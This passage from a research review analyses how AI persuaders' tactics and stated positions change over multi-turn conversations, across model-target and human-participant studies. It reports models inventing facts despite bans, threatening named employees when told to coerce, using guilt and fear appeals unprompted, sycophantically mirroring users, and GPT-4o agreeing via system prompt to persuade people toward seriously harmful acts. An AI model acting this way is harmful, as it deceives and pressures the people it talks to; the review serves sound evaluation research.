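The persuasion condition is the most relevant to drift, because its instructions give the model a goal but forbid it to invent facts. The persuader made a false claim in 57% of these conversations, compared with 3.5% at baseline. The table shows this conduct alongside the models' refusals. The percentages are shares of all conversations in each condition, so they compare every model on the same cases and avoid the selection problem in PersuSafety.

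| Persuader | Refused to persuade | False claim despite the ban | Refused to coerce | Made a threat when told to coerce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2% | 49% | 26% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | 37% | 95% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 80% | 3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 13% | 1% | 71% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 81% | 1% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4% | 77% | 1% | 98% |

How often a model refuses is again a poor guide to how it behaves. GPT-5.4 almost never refused to persuade, yet it made the fewest false claims. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with about three-quarters of the coercion tasks but hardly ever threatened anyone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, in contrast, refused most often but made false claims nearly three times as often as GPT-5.4. When its instructions allowed deception, Sonnet refused in 69% of conversations and made a false claim in 39%, so at least 8% of the conversations contained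 both.

An LLM judge identified false claims by checking the persuader's statements against the case documents. Some of these claims may be honest mistakes. An audit found that 23% of the judge's flags were wrong, and Smith and colleagues then excluded several common types of error from the count. The count also leaves out invented claims that no document contradicts. Smith and colleagues examined 30 approvals from the software case, under the deception instructions, that contained no counted false claim. In 24 of them, the reviewer relied at least partly on a claim about the system that the documents neither supported nor contradicted.

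Persuaders gained little by breaking the ban on false claims. Based on the reported shares, reviewers approved about 30% of the persuasion conversations with a false claim and 24% of those without one. Even this small difference may not come from the false claims, because the two groups also differ in models and cases.

The persuaders' techniques also differed from those in PersuSafety. Appeals to authority, such as citing the review policy, appeared in 87% of persuasion conversations, and flattery in 31%. In 38%, the persuader used a form of the foot-in-the-door technique, treating a small point the reviewer had already conceded as a step towards approval. False urgency and other appeals to scarcity appeared in only 11%. The judge found manipulation in 52%, but this category is broad and includes, for example, describing an error rate of 0.25% as a 99.75% success rate. A model's tactics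 in one setting may not predict its tactics in another, because a reviewer with a rulebook invites arguments about rules rather than the emotional arguments an anxious customer invites.

### Whether coercion pays

In the coercion condition, the persuader could file reports against the reviewer or a named employee. In one conversation, Grok 4.20 threatened to report a product manager to the personnel department unless the reviewer approved. In 64% to 91% of their conversations, Gemini, Grok and Kimi used a tool that put a named person at risk. The two Claude models mostly only logged the software review as an obstacle to release, a routine step that is at most ambiguously coercive.

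Across the three cases, coercion instructions raised the approval rate over the baseline by 5.7 percentage points, persuasion instructions by 18.9 and deception instructions by 31.2. Part of each gain came from extra chances, because persuaders could continue after a rejection, while baseline conversations ended at the first decision. By the reviewer's first reply, the gains were only 0.7, 1.5 and 5.0 points, respectively.

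The threats seem to have achieved little. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made a threat and Kimi K2.6 almost always did, yet reviewers approved the proposal in 18% of the coercion conversations with each. Gemini and Grok made threats in every conversation and won approval in only 13% and 12% of them. When reviewers rejected a proposal after a threat, they mentioned the coercion 80% of the time and usually added that it had not affected their decision. When they approved, they never gave the threat as a reason, although a reviewer that had given in might not admit it.

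Coercion had more effect when two models negotiated a meeting time as equals. Persuaders told to coerce got their preferred slot in 53.5% of negotiations, up from 2.7% at baseline, but another 44.7% ended with no meeting. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average result was 0.54, compared with 0.51 at baseline and 0.78 for deception. As targets, Gemma 4 accepted the coercer's slot in 79% of negotiations and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 13%.

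These figures may understate how effective threats can be, because the instructions forbade the coercer to compromise and a configuration error ended its negotiations after eight messages instead of twelve. Still, in most of these settings, a persuader that chose tactics by how well they worked would have little reason to use threats.

### Separating instructions, incentives and resistance

Instructions largely explain the threats in Smith and colleagues' study, since the prompt asked for them. The false claims in the persuasion condition are harder to attribute to instructions, because the prompt demanded approval but also prohibited fabrication. Experiments with human participants have also found manipulative cues from models that were not told to manipulate.

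The baseline removed both the persuader's goal of winning approval and the reviewer's rejections, so it does not show which of the two led to the false claims. Its conversations were also shorter, which left less room for errors.

Examining the persuader's first message could separate these causes, because the persuader writes it before meeting any resistance. If false claims are already common there, the demand for approval is enough to produce them. If they become common only after a rejection, resistance contributes to them, and the pattern would be tactical escalation. Smith and colleagues report when approvals came but not when each tactic first appeared. They have released their transcripts under controlled access, so other researchers could check this. CogManip and the Attempt to Persuade Eval, a benchmark of whether models try to persuade people on harmful topics, already score conversations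 turn by turn.

A lack of honest arguments may also contribute to fabrication. Smith and colleagues chose proposals that a competent reviewer should reject, so the persuader had a weak honest case. In a separate experiment, which also banned fabrication, they had a model try to draw a fellow AI researcher away from its project. The persuader could run evaluations and post real results to support its case, and it rarely invented facts. It still raised the rate at which the other researcher changed direction by 21.4 percentage points. The experiment used a partly different set of models and a different judge, so the contrast is only suggestive. A cleaner test would give the same persuader the same stubborn target and vary only how much true evidence the persuader has.

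## How tactics and stated positions change from turn to turn

PersuSafety gives each conversation one score, but several newer studies label every turn. Their results seem to conflict. In one study, tactics shift towards emotional pressure over four turns, while in another, attempts to persuade become rarer over ten turns. All of these studies count a message and its reply as one turn.

### The order of tactics in CogManip

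*CogManip* has 13 models play an assistant with a hidden objective. Its 1,000 scenarios are split equally among emotional support, decisions where the rules are unclear, social controversies, purchases and life planning. In one purchase scenario, a person close to retirement can't decide between safe deposits and a riskier investment. The assistant's prompt describes the user's weaknesses. GPT-4o plays the user, and every conversation lasts four turns.

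An LLM judge, also GPT-4o, lists which of 15 manipulation strategies appear in each turn, then scores each strategy from 0 to 10 for the whole dialogue. The strategies follow a rough sequence. In the early turns, models more often blur definitions, endorse the user's mistakes or blame a problem on the user's own sensitivity. Invented facts, false claims of authority and feigned concessions cluster in the middle. Emotional blackmail and attempts to make the user dependent on the assistant come mainly at the end. The paper describes this as a staged process in which a model first controls how the user defines the problem, then distorts information, and finally applies emotional pressure.

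This is evidence that the mix of tactics changes, but not that manipulation becomes more intense. Each 0-to-10 score covers a whole dialogue, so the scores can't show change between turns. The turn-by-turn results are densities, which show when each strategy was most common but not how common it was compared with the others. Suppose the models blur a definition 40, 30, 20 and 10 times in the four turns, and use emotional blackmail 1, 2, 3 and 4 times. Blurring would peak early and blackmail late, as in the study, but the total would fall from 41 to 14. A count of all the strategies in each turn would be more informative, but the paper reports only a separate curve for each strategy.

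Most of the tactics in the sequence were also rare. Invented facts, false authority, feigned concessions and emotional blackmail each averaged less than 1 point out of 10. The three most common strategies, at more than 3 points each, were flattery, pretending to share the user's goals and pretending to be neutral, none of which appears in the reported sequence. The two kinds of pretence follow almost directly from the task, because the prompt gives the assistant a hidden objective and forbids the assistant from mentioning it.

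The judge's definitions make some strategies likely to show up later even if the models' conduct stays the same. A feigned concession typically takes several messages, because the assistant first softens its tone and builds trust, then returns to the hidden objective. One sign of induced dependency is that the assistant withholds concrete solutions for at least two turns in a row, so that sign cannot appear in the first turn.

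The prompt also encourages models to change tactics. Before each reply, the model writes private notes on the user's current state, whether its last strategy worked and what it will try next. A commitment effect would favour repeating the same tactics, so the notes are a likely source of the variety. A model that switches from false authority to guilt under these instructions has escalated its tactics, but the switch is weak evidence of what a model would do if it weren't told to rethink its approach every turn.

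The judge read the models' private notes as well as their messages. This makes intent easier to recognise, for example when a model plans a compliment to lower the user's guard, but the user sees only the compliment. The judge's instructions also tell it to identify as many strategies as possible and not to "give 0 lightly", which probably inflates the scores. Human annotators scored 1,680 of the dialogues. After the researchers adjusted for each annotator's scoring habits, the judge's totals had a moderate correlation of 0.459 with the human totals. Because these totals cover whole dialogues, the correlation doesn't establish that the judge assigned tactics to the right turns.

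The two late tactics, emotional blackmail and dependency, had the strongest negative correlations with the simulated user's resistance, at −0.81 and −0.73. These were calculated across 65 averages, one for each combination of model and scenario type. They provide little evidence about real people, because the same judge scored both the tactics and the resistance, and the simulated user's prompt set a 30% to 60% chance of wavering whenever the assistant targeted a weakness.

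The tactics models used late in a conversation also depended on their goal. In 4,000 further dialogues, the researchers changed two models' instructions. When they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to prioritize a particular outcome, such as prolonging the conversation, its scores for dependency and emotional blackmail rose by 0.70 and 0.36. When they told it to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, those scores fell by 1.41 and 1.03. For GPT-5.4, neither change made much difference to how well the simulated user resisted.

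### Attempts that fade in longer conversations

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025) measures whether each message tries to persuade at all. Its Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) contains 600 claims, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and acts that almost everyone considers seriously harmful, such as torture. The persuader's system prompt names one claim and tells the model to persuade "as if your life depends on it". GPT-4o plays a target whose initial belief in the claim is between 0 and 20 out of 100.

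After each reply, GPT-4o judges from the whole conversation whether the latest message is an attempt to move the target towards the claim. Another model checks for refusals. Every message therefore counts as an attempt, a non-attempt or a refusal.

Three researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand, and the judge matched their majority verdict 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.66. On the seriously harmful topics, agreement was 77% and kappa was 0.55. The test was fairly demanding because the sample left out refusals, which are easy to recognise, and included a large share of the rare non-attempts. The choice of judge mattered little, as GPT-4o's attempt rate on the harmful topics ranged from 56% to 65% when five judges scored the same conversations.

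APE conversations normally last three turns. When Kowal and colleagues extended them to ten, most early messages attempted to persuade, but the share that did so declined as the conversation went on. They explain that long discussions often wander onto side topics or turn sycophantic. In either case, the persuader has drifted from its goal. They tested only GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B at ten turns, so newer models might keep trying to persuade for longer.

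The decline had barely begun by the third turn. On harmless facts, the judge found no non-attempts in the first turn, 8 in the second and 37 in the third, out of roughly 1,000 messages at each turn.

The share of attempts can fall for reasons other than goal loss. The target may come to accept the claim, which leaves the persuader with nothing to argue about. The target's instructions allow it to change its mind gradually, and the researchers did not track its belief in these experiments. A persuader that starts to refuse halfway through would also lower the share. The decline is credible as a description of the messages, but its cause is less certain. Separate counts of digressions, flattery, late refusals and targets who had already agreed would help identify the cause.

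A yes-or-no label also doesn't measure how forceful a message is, so a polite argument and a threat each count as one attempt. Kowal and colleagues chose this label after finer scales failed. They had asked persuaders to argue at a randomly chosen intensity and the judge to rate each message on the same scale. The table shows how often the rating matched the requested intensity.

| Levels on the scale | Expected by chance | GPT-4o as persuader | Llama 3.1 8B as persuader |
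|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 86% | 70% |
| 3 | 33% | 58% | 44% |
| 100 | 1% | 2% | 1% |

On the 100-point scale, the judge often gave the same few scores, such as 85. The test is strict, because it counts a rating of 70 as wrong when the requested intensity was 71. Some of the errors may also come from the persuader, whose prompt told it to argue as if its life depended on it at every requested intensity, so a message at intensity 10 may not have been mild. Even so, studies that use ten-point scales probably have a milder version of the same problem.

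### Refusing to help but agreeing to persuade

Models can refuse to help with an act and still agree to persuade someone else to commit it. Kowal and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the 100 seriously harmful acts. It refused every time a user asked for help with one, but when the system prompt told it to talk another person into the act, it tried to do so in 59 cases.

The two requests differed in more than their aim. One came from the user and the other from the system prompt, which models often treat as having more authority. Direct help would also have required practical instructions, while persuasion required only arguments. The experiment does not show which difference caused the result, but the result is still a serious gap in the safeguards because an operator can write any system prompt. The remaining refusals were easy to remove, since GPT-4o refused almost none of the harmful persuasion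 tasks after the researchers fine-tuned it to ignore its safety training.

The AI safety organisation FAR.AI later repeated the test with newer models. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on the seriously harmful topics. Both models refused 15% to 20% of the tasks on conspiracy theories and undermining human control, though earlier versions had accepted nearly all of them. Gemini 3 Pro attempted almost every task, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro had attempted 35% of the harmful ones.

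Gemini 3 Pro attempted about 90% of the harmful tasks when it reasoned little before answering and about 25% when it reasoned a lot. The rate was 75% when the prompt left out two sentences, one saying that the model's life depended on success and one describing the task as a research study. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at every level of reasoning. Developers can evidently train a model to refuse such tasks, but a later version of a model may be worse at this than the one before it.

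These refusals also limit what researchers can learn about drift from APE. A model that refuses in its first message leaves no trajectory to study, so on extreme topics researchers can only use the more compliant models to test whether persuasion attempts fade. The harmless topics are more useful here because every model in the original test accepted them.

### A trained persuader that asks before it argues

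Some changes in tactics are part of a sensible plan. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained by reinforcement learning to persuade simulated targets. After each exchange, the training system asks the target three yes-or-no questions, including whether it feels more open to the proposal than before. The persuader earns a reward when the probability of "yes" rises, and another based on the target's final decision. On 120 new scenarios, the trained model won full agreement in 52.5% of conversations, up from 5.0% before training. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the untrained models, reached 25.8%.

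About 80% of the trained model's first messages contain an open question about the target's concerns. Questions then become much rarer, while detailed plans and requests for a commitment peak in the middle of the conversation. In one example, a laboratory manager wants a senior scientist to register a study plan in advance and repeat an experiment before submitting a paper. The persuader first asks why the scientist is reluctant. Its third message proposes a 30-day procedure with no forms or committees, and its fourth lets the scientist set the terms. The scientist agrees after the fifth message.

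A crude drift score would probably flag both this conversation and the running-shoe sale in Su and colleagues' benchmark, because requests for commitment rise from zero. But here the persuader changed its approach after asking for the scientist's objection, and nothing in the summary of its moves suggests pressure. The order of the moves alone does not prove that the persuader was honest either, because the study tracks questions, evidence, plans, requests for commitment and reminders that the choice is the target's, but not whether the evidence was true.

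The paper attributes the sequence to training and says it emerged without explicit instruction about the stages of a conversation, but every persuader's prompt included advice that began with "Diagnose first". Part of the training reward also came from a judge that favoured open questions before arguments. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed a similar order with the same prompt and no training, so the prompt explains at least some of the sequence. Training may have contributed more to the concrete plans that followed the questions, since the untrained Qwen model also asked fewer questions over time but offered far fewer plans.

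### Stated positions over five turns

Models' stated positions also change over a conversation. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 play a user who put pressure on 13 assistants. The conversations were in Brazilian Portuguese and covered 38 topics, from abortion law to vaccine safety. The assistants had no assigned position to defend, so they were closer to targets than to persuaders. The simulated user supported a claim, opposed it or was undecided. Users with a view argued for their side, while undecided users explored both. The user repeatedly asked for the assistant's opinion in direct questioning but never in a debate.

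Most of the study's results are based only on the fifth reply. But for a sample of conversations, an LLM judge labelled each of the five replies as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it, neutral or refusing to engage. The table shows the 289 conversations in which all five labels were valid.

| Course of the conversation | Share |
|---|---|
| Same label in all five turns | 31.5% |
| From neutrality or refusal to agreement with the claim | 26.6% |
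| From neutrality or refusal to disagreement with the claim | 22.5% |
| Any other course | 19.4% |

Errors by the judge account for some of these changes. When the researchers reran the judge with slightly different instructions, it gave the same label 92% of the time. An error rate of about 4% per label would produce roughly that level of agreement. If the errors were independent, that rate would make about 18% of conversations with a constant position appear to change at least once, far less than the 68.5% observed.

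In the table, assistants took up a position more often than they reversed one. In nearly half of the conversations, the assistant began without a view and ended with one. It switched sides in at most 19.4%. An assistant that says it has no opinion and then gives one when the user insists has changed its stated position, but it may be revealing a view it would have given in any conversation where someone pressed hard enough.

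Direct questioning and debate produced different patterns over time. The next table covers only users who had a view of their own. Its last column gives the share of conversations in which the assistant did not start on the user's side but ended there.

| | On the user's side, turn 1 | On the user's side, turn 5 | Moved to the user's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questioning | 22% | 71% | 51.0% |
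| Debate | 41% | 78% | 36.3% |

Nogueira and colleagues attribute the difference to how the conversations start. When a user asks for an opinion, the assistant often opens with a disclaimer that an AI has no personal views, then gives way as the user insists. In a debate, the assistant has no such question to decline, so it responds to the user's arguments and often concedes them in its first reply, which leaves less room for movement later. This explanation fits the numbers, but the paper's phrase "instant sycophancy" overstates the contrast. In debates, 59% of first replies did not side with the user, and the share that did nearly doubled by the fifth turn.

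An assistant can agree with a user without being sycophantic. One that always says vaccines are safe will match only the users who already think so. If equal numbers of users take each side, assistants with fixed views match half of them, so a rise from 22% to 50% could come entirely from assistants stating views they would give any user. A share above 50% requires some assistants to mirror the user, taking whichever side the user takes. If *r* is the share of matching replies, mirroring must occur in at least 2*r* − 1 of the combinations of assistant and topic. By the fifth turn, that minimum is 42% under direct questioning and 56% in debates, so much of the movement is mirroring.

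The assistants seem to respond to what the user is demanding at that moment, and the number of turns probably does not drive the change. The simulated user had instructions to escalate during direct questioning: in the third turn it demanded that the assistant pick a side, in the fourth it confronted the assistant, and in the fifth it applied maximum pressure. When an undecided user asked directly, 96% of the assistants' replies took a side by the fourth turn. In debates with an undecided user, only 8% did so at the start, and the share did not catch up with direct questioning until the fifth turn.

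In debates, the user also offers facts and examples, so some changes of position may be justified. Nogueira and colleagues tested this indirectly by varying the strength of the user. They took 200 cases in which an assistant had taken a side with an undecided user, then had a new user argue for the opposite side. As the new user, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded the assistant in 71.0% of cases, while the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sabiazinho-4 succeeded in 59.3% and 58.6%. Better arguments apparently helped, but weaker ones still worked most of the time. In other debates, several assistants conceded arguments against the scientific consensus on vaccines and evolution, and it is hard to call those concessions justified.

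Some of these reversals are chance variation, because two runs of the same conversation with identical settings gave the same final verdict only 79.1% of the time. Three of the assistants, Kimi K2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, gave way under pressure in only 6% to 27% of cases, whichever model played the user. An assistant instructed to defend a claim might resist more than these did.

### Why some studies find escalation and others find fading

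The four studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the course of a conversation.

| Study | Turns | Task of the tested model | Behaviour of the other side | Label for each turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CogManip* | 4 | Pursue a hidden objective and plan every reply | Often wavers when the model targets a weakness | Types of manipulation |
| Kowal and colleagues | 3 or 10 | Persuade the target of one claim | Starts in disbelief and may come round | Attempt, non-attempt or refusal |
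| *Implicit Beliefs* | Up to 10 | Win agreement, after first asking about concerns | Resists pressure and repetition | Types of conversational move |
| Nogueira and colleagues | 5 | None beyond replying to the user | Presses harder each turn | Stated position |

Much of the apparent conflict between CogManip and APE comes from their different scoring. For example, if ten conversations all open with a polite argument, six persuaders might be chatting about something else by the tenth turn, while three of the other four appeal to guilt. APE would record a fall in attempts from 100% to 40%, and CogManip's method would show guilt clustering at the end. Both would be correct because persuasion can become rarer and harsher at the same time. Neither study measured both frequency and harshness in the same conversations.

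Conversation length may explain most of the remaining difference between the two studies. CogManip stops after four turns, and the two studies' results hardly differ over the first three. In APE, more than 96% of messages on harmless facts were still persuasion attempts in the third turn. Tactics could therefore harden early in a conversation and the model drift from its goal later, but no one has run CogManip's scenarios long enough to find out.

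How often the model is reminded of its assigned goal is another likely cause. CogManip has the model revisit its objective in private notes before every reply, while an APE persuader receives its claim only once, in a system prompt that gets farther from the latest message as the transcript grows. Shen and colleagues found that restating a safety rule next to the new request largely restored compliance with the rule, so regular notes about the objective could plausibly prevent goal loss too. CogManip's notes also have the model plan its next move, which encourages new tactics.

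The target's behaviour probably determines which tactics the persuader keeps using. CogManip's simulated user is likely to waver when the assistant finds a weakness, so emotional pressure often gets a response. The targets in the reinforcement learning study have instructions to end a conversation that becomes repetitive or pushy, so the persuader would have lost its reward by using the same tactics. An APE target can agree, which leaves no need for persuasion, or keep objecting until the persuader starts to agree with it. The second outcome resembles what happened to the assistants in the opinion study, although they had no goal to drift from.

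None of the studies varied these factors one at a time, so their relative weight is a matter of judgement. Differences in scoring and length are enough to reconcile the findings, while the effects of the goal and the target are plausible but untested. A useful experiment would run APE's ten-turn conversations with and without CogManip's private notes, against the same kind of target. If the notes kept the attempts going, the original decline would be due more to the goal appearing only once than to the length of the conversation.

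## Experiments with human participants

Nearly all the targets in the studies so far were language models, so those studies can't show how people respond. Experiments with people can, provided they measure changes in the target's belief separately from changes in the persuader's conduct, since either can change without the other. A customer may decide to buy a water filter after seeing the laboratory report in the second message, while the model stays polite throughout. Another customer may never change their mind, even as the model's appeals to guilt escalate with every reply.

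### Google DeepMind's study of manipulation

In the largest of these experiments, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each participant considered a public policy, a choice between a safe and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two food supplements. They gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with the model for at least five exchanges, and then gave it again.

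The model had a covert goal of moving the participant towards one option. For one group, it also had instructions to use specific manipulative cues. For another, it had only the goal and instructions not to deceive the participant or invent information. A third group had no conversation and instead turned over cards with arguments that favoured one side.

The table shows two of the study's four outcomes, calculated from its raw counts. The share who changed sides covers only participants who initially opposed the option the model or cards favoured. The share who committed money covers everyone who agreed to donate, invest or spend part of their bonus payment. The charity, funds and supplements were fictitious, as participants learned afterwards.

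| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Goal and instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides, public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides, finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides, health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Committed money, public policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Committed money, finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Committed money, health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The conversations had their largest effect in finance, where the odds of changing sides were 3.4 times as high with the manipulative model as with the cards. Donations and bets tracked beliefs less closely. In public policy, the increase in donations was not statistically significant, although more people agreed to sign a petition (39% and 40% after the two kinds of conversation, 34% after the cards). In finance, participants bet on the mix of funds they had finally chosen, so the increase in betting may reflect confidence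 in their own choice rather than agreement with the model.

The results in health were weak partly because the health cards used for comparison, which quoted supposed reviews from other users, changed more minds than the cards on other subjects. Participants also found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive about health. Results differed by country too, mostly between India and the other two, so none of these percentages is a general measure of how persuasive Gemini is.

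### Why more cues did not mean more success

For the public policy conversations only, an LLM judge checked the model's replies for eight manipulative cues, including false urgency, social pressure and appeals to guilt or fear. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. The lower figure matters more for drift because the model used those cues without being told to. They did not necessarily break its instructions, because a ban on deception does not rule out an appeal to guilt.

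Both rates pool all the replies in a condition regardless of order, so they cannot show whether the model's tactics escalated. The judge is also less reliable on subtle cases, with 95% accuracy on clear examples but 57% on a set chosen to include difficult ones.

The cue rate was more than three times as high with instructions to manipulate, but none of the four public policy outcomes differed significantly between the two kinds of conversation. Across all three subjects, the instructions to manipulate produced a significantly larger effect in three of twelve comparisons, all of them about belief rather than behaviour.

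One likely reason is that some cues persuade people and others backfire. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. The total number of cues can therefore rise without the model becoming more persuasive.

Causation may also run in the opposite direction. If the model appeals to guilt because a participant is resisting, the appeal will be more common in failed conversations even if it doesn't make the model less persuasive. Belief ratings taken during the conversation would help to separate these explanations, but participants rated their beliefs only at the start and the end.

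Ordinary argument may also have produced most of the persuasion. Even when the model was instructed to manipulate, about 70% of its replies contained none of the eight cues. Akbulut and colleagues cite an earlier large experiment in which the amount of factual content was one of the main sources of persuasion. If the same is true here, both versions of the model could persuade with facts, which were more effective than the cues, and adding the cues made little difference.

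### When beliefs move

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, also measured belief during the conversation. In their PersuasionTrace experiments, GPT-5 argued against each participant's initial view. After every message from the model, participants again rated their belief in the claim from 0 to 100. The model was allowed to lie, and each message could contain at most 300 characters.

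The study covers 255 conversations, one per participant. In 149 of them, each side sent four messages. The other 106 were about personal decisions, such as whether to leave a job, and had two to ten messages each. GPT-5 changed beliefs significantly more than a conversation about an unrelated topic did, although only nine people took part in that comparison.

Ratings after each message can reveal differences that ratings taken only before and after the conversation would miss. Suppose one person's ratings are 40, 75, 70, 66 and 65, and another's are 40, 46, 52, 59 and 65. Both rose by 25 points overall, but the first person was persuaded by a single message and then had some doubts, while the second became a little more convinced each time.

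Moore and colleagues looked for such patterns in 84 four-turn conversations about the claim that social media are making people stupid. A clustering algorithm sorted the participants into two groups. The 44 people in one group barely changed their views, with an average final shift of about 4 points. The 40 in the other changed their views mostly early in the conversation and then moved partly back, ending with an average shift of about 44 points. The overall average of about 23 points describes neither group well.

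The researchers had set the algorithm to find two groups, so it would have divided the participants in two even if their shifts formed a smooth range. Some of the drift back may be regression to the mean. The high-shift group includes some people whose early ratings were high by chance, and such ratings tend to fall when they are measured again. The early movement is better supported than the division into two types of people.

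The study also scored the persuader's messages for logic, emotion and appeals to authority. An increase of one standard deviation in emotional content was associated with about twice the odds of a participant being in the high-shift group. However, the researchers averaged these scores over each conversation before relating them to belief, so the result does not show whether the emotional messages came before the shift. Their data include a score and a belief rating for every message, so a later analysis could test this.

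Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tracked acceptance over five turns, each consisting of a message from the persuader and a response. Their 480 participants, recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, talked to GPT-4.1 about healthy eating. One group talked to the persuader alone. In the other three, a second AI agent called Yuu joined as another target of persuasion. Yuu expressed doubts at first and gave in at the third turn in two of these groups, but never gave in with the remaining group.

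After the conversation, participants reread it and rated how far they had accepted the persuasion at each of their messages. Acceptance jumped between the second and third turns in both groups where Yuu gave in. It rose gradually with the persuader alone and most slowly where Yuu held out. The persuader kept the same instructions throughout, so the most likely cause of the jump is Yuu's change of mind rather than a change in the persuader's tactics. Participants may also have remembered their acceptance as more sudden than it was, because Yuu giving in was an obvious turning point in the conversation.

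The effect on attitudes was weaker than the paper's title suggests. On a 5-point scale, participants who chatted with Yuu before it was persuaded changed by 0.625 points more than those whose Yuu stayed unpersuaded. But neither group with a persuaded Yuu differed significantly from the group that had only the persuader, and the one without the friendly chat changed by 0.158 points less on average than the persuader-only group. The study gives better evidence that a sceptical companion protects people, since participants with an unpersuaded Yuu changed by 0.358 points less than those with no companion.

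### Predicting belief change from the transcript

If manipulative tactics reliably changed beliefs, a reader could tell from a transcript how far the target's beliefs had shifted. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) tested this with 1,035 people in the US and the UK. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. In some groups, the model had a hidden incentive that was either harmful, such as promoting risky investments, or beneficial. The model also had a profile of some participants.

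Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved by about 16 points on average, regardless of direction, but the median change was close to zero. The 16-point average does not measure the effect of manipulation, because every group talked to the model and people also give somewhat different answers when they rate the same statement twice.

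The researchers then applied nine automated scores from earlier work to the transcripts. Only one, a general persuasiveness rating associated with PersuSafety, correlated significantly with the size of the belief change, and the correlation was weak (0.137). A check for whether the model had used any unethical strategy had effectively no correlation (−0.023). Shen and colleagues conclude that such tools classify language but do not predict its effect on people.

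Four language models did better when asked directly to predict each participant's final rating. The correlations between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. But even GPT-4o, the best of the four, was wrong by an average of 14.3 points, compared with about 16 for predicting that nobody would change their mind. Without participants' profiles, the other three models had average errors between 15.6 and 16.6 points, about the same as predicting no change.

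The models also saw each participant's initial rating, which is informative in itself. A person who starts at 5 can move up 95 points but down only 5. Some of the correlation may therefore have nothing to do with the conversation, and a forecast based on the initial rating alone would show how much. For now, neither a list of tactics nor a model's reading of the transcript is a good substitute for asking the target.

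### A persuader that retreats

In a study of spoken conversations, the AI persuader behaved differently depending on which side it had to defend. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) recruited 616 people in the UK to discuss feminism. Three groups talked to GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, averaging 10.4 minutes and about 16 turns. A control group instead recorded a short statement of their own views. Before and afterwards, participants rated feminism on a scale from 0 ("not gone far enough") to 10 ("gone too far").

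The model either had instructions to maintain one of these positions if it was tenable or had no assigned position, and it had no instructions to persuade anyone. Compared with the control group, participants moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the model defended that view, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it defended the opposite view. With no assigned position, the model still moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

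An LLM judge compared how the model argued in each condition. The percentages below are shares of whole conversations.

| Conduct of the model | No position | "Not far enough" | "Too far" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced new evidence | 73% | 98% | 88% |
| Engaged with the participant's own reasons | 74% | 85% | 52% |

When it argued that feminism had gone too far, the model also hedged in 89% of conversations and changed the subject in 55%, both well above the rates in the other conditions. It engaged with the reasons of 92% of the participants who agreed with it but only 25% of those who disagreed. This resembles goal loss more than tactical escalation, because a persuader that avoids its opponent's arguments has partly stopped making its case. But the judge gave each conversation a single label, which doesn't show whether the model became evasive over time or was evasive from its first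 reply.

The study includes an exploratory turn-by-turn measure of the model's wording. A program converted each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings had similar lists, and measured how far the conversation moved from its opening. When the model defended the "too far" position, its wording drifted steadily from the opening and moved closer to the participant's in later turns. The model could have been conceding, or it could have been answering a repeated objection, since a good rebuttal uses many of the same words as the objection. The estimates for the longest conversations are also very uncertain.

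Frantzi and colleagues also looked for sycophancy, defined as affirming the participant and softening or avoiding any real challenge. The judge found it in at least 87% of conversations in every condition. Participants who encountered it found the model more persuasive, but it had no detectable association with how far their opinions moved. This is weak evidence that sycophancy has no effect, because very few conversations lacked it and the margin of error is about half a point either way. The results do suggest that how persuasive people find a model is a poor guide to how much it changed their minds.

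### Coverage of the two curves

The five studies give much more information about the targets' beliefs than about changes in the persuaders' conduct.

| Study | Target's belief | Persuader's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Before and after | Cues scored in each reply but reported as one pooled rate |
| Moore and colleagues | After every message from the persuader | Rhetoric scored in each message but averaged over the conversation |
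| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | Before and after | Scored for the whole conversation |
| Frantzi and colleagues | Before and after | Tactics scored for the whole conversation, similarity of wording at each turn |
| Sasaki and Inaba | At each turn, from memory | Tactics not scored |

None of these studies reports how the use of manipulative tactics changed over the conversation, so they don't show whether it escalates with human targets. Akbulut and colleagues could probably measure this from their existing labels, because their judge scored individual replies. They would need to account for differences in conversation length, since participants who continued beyond the required five exchanges may have been unusually interested or unusually hard to convince.

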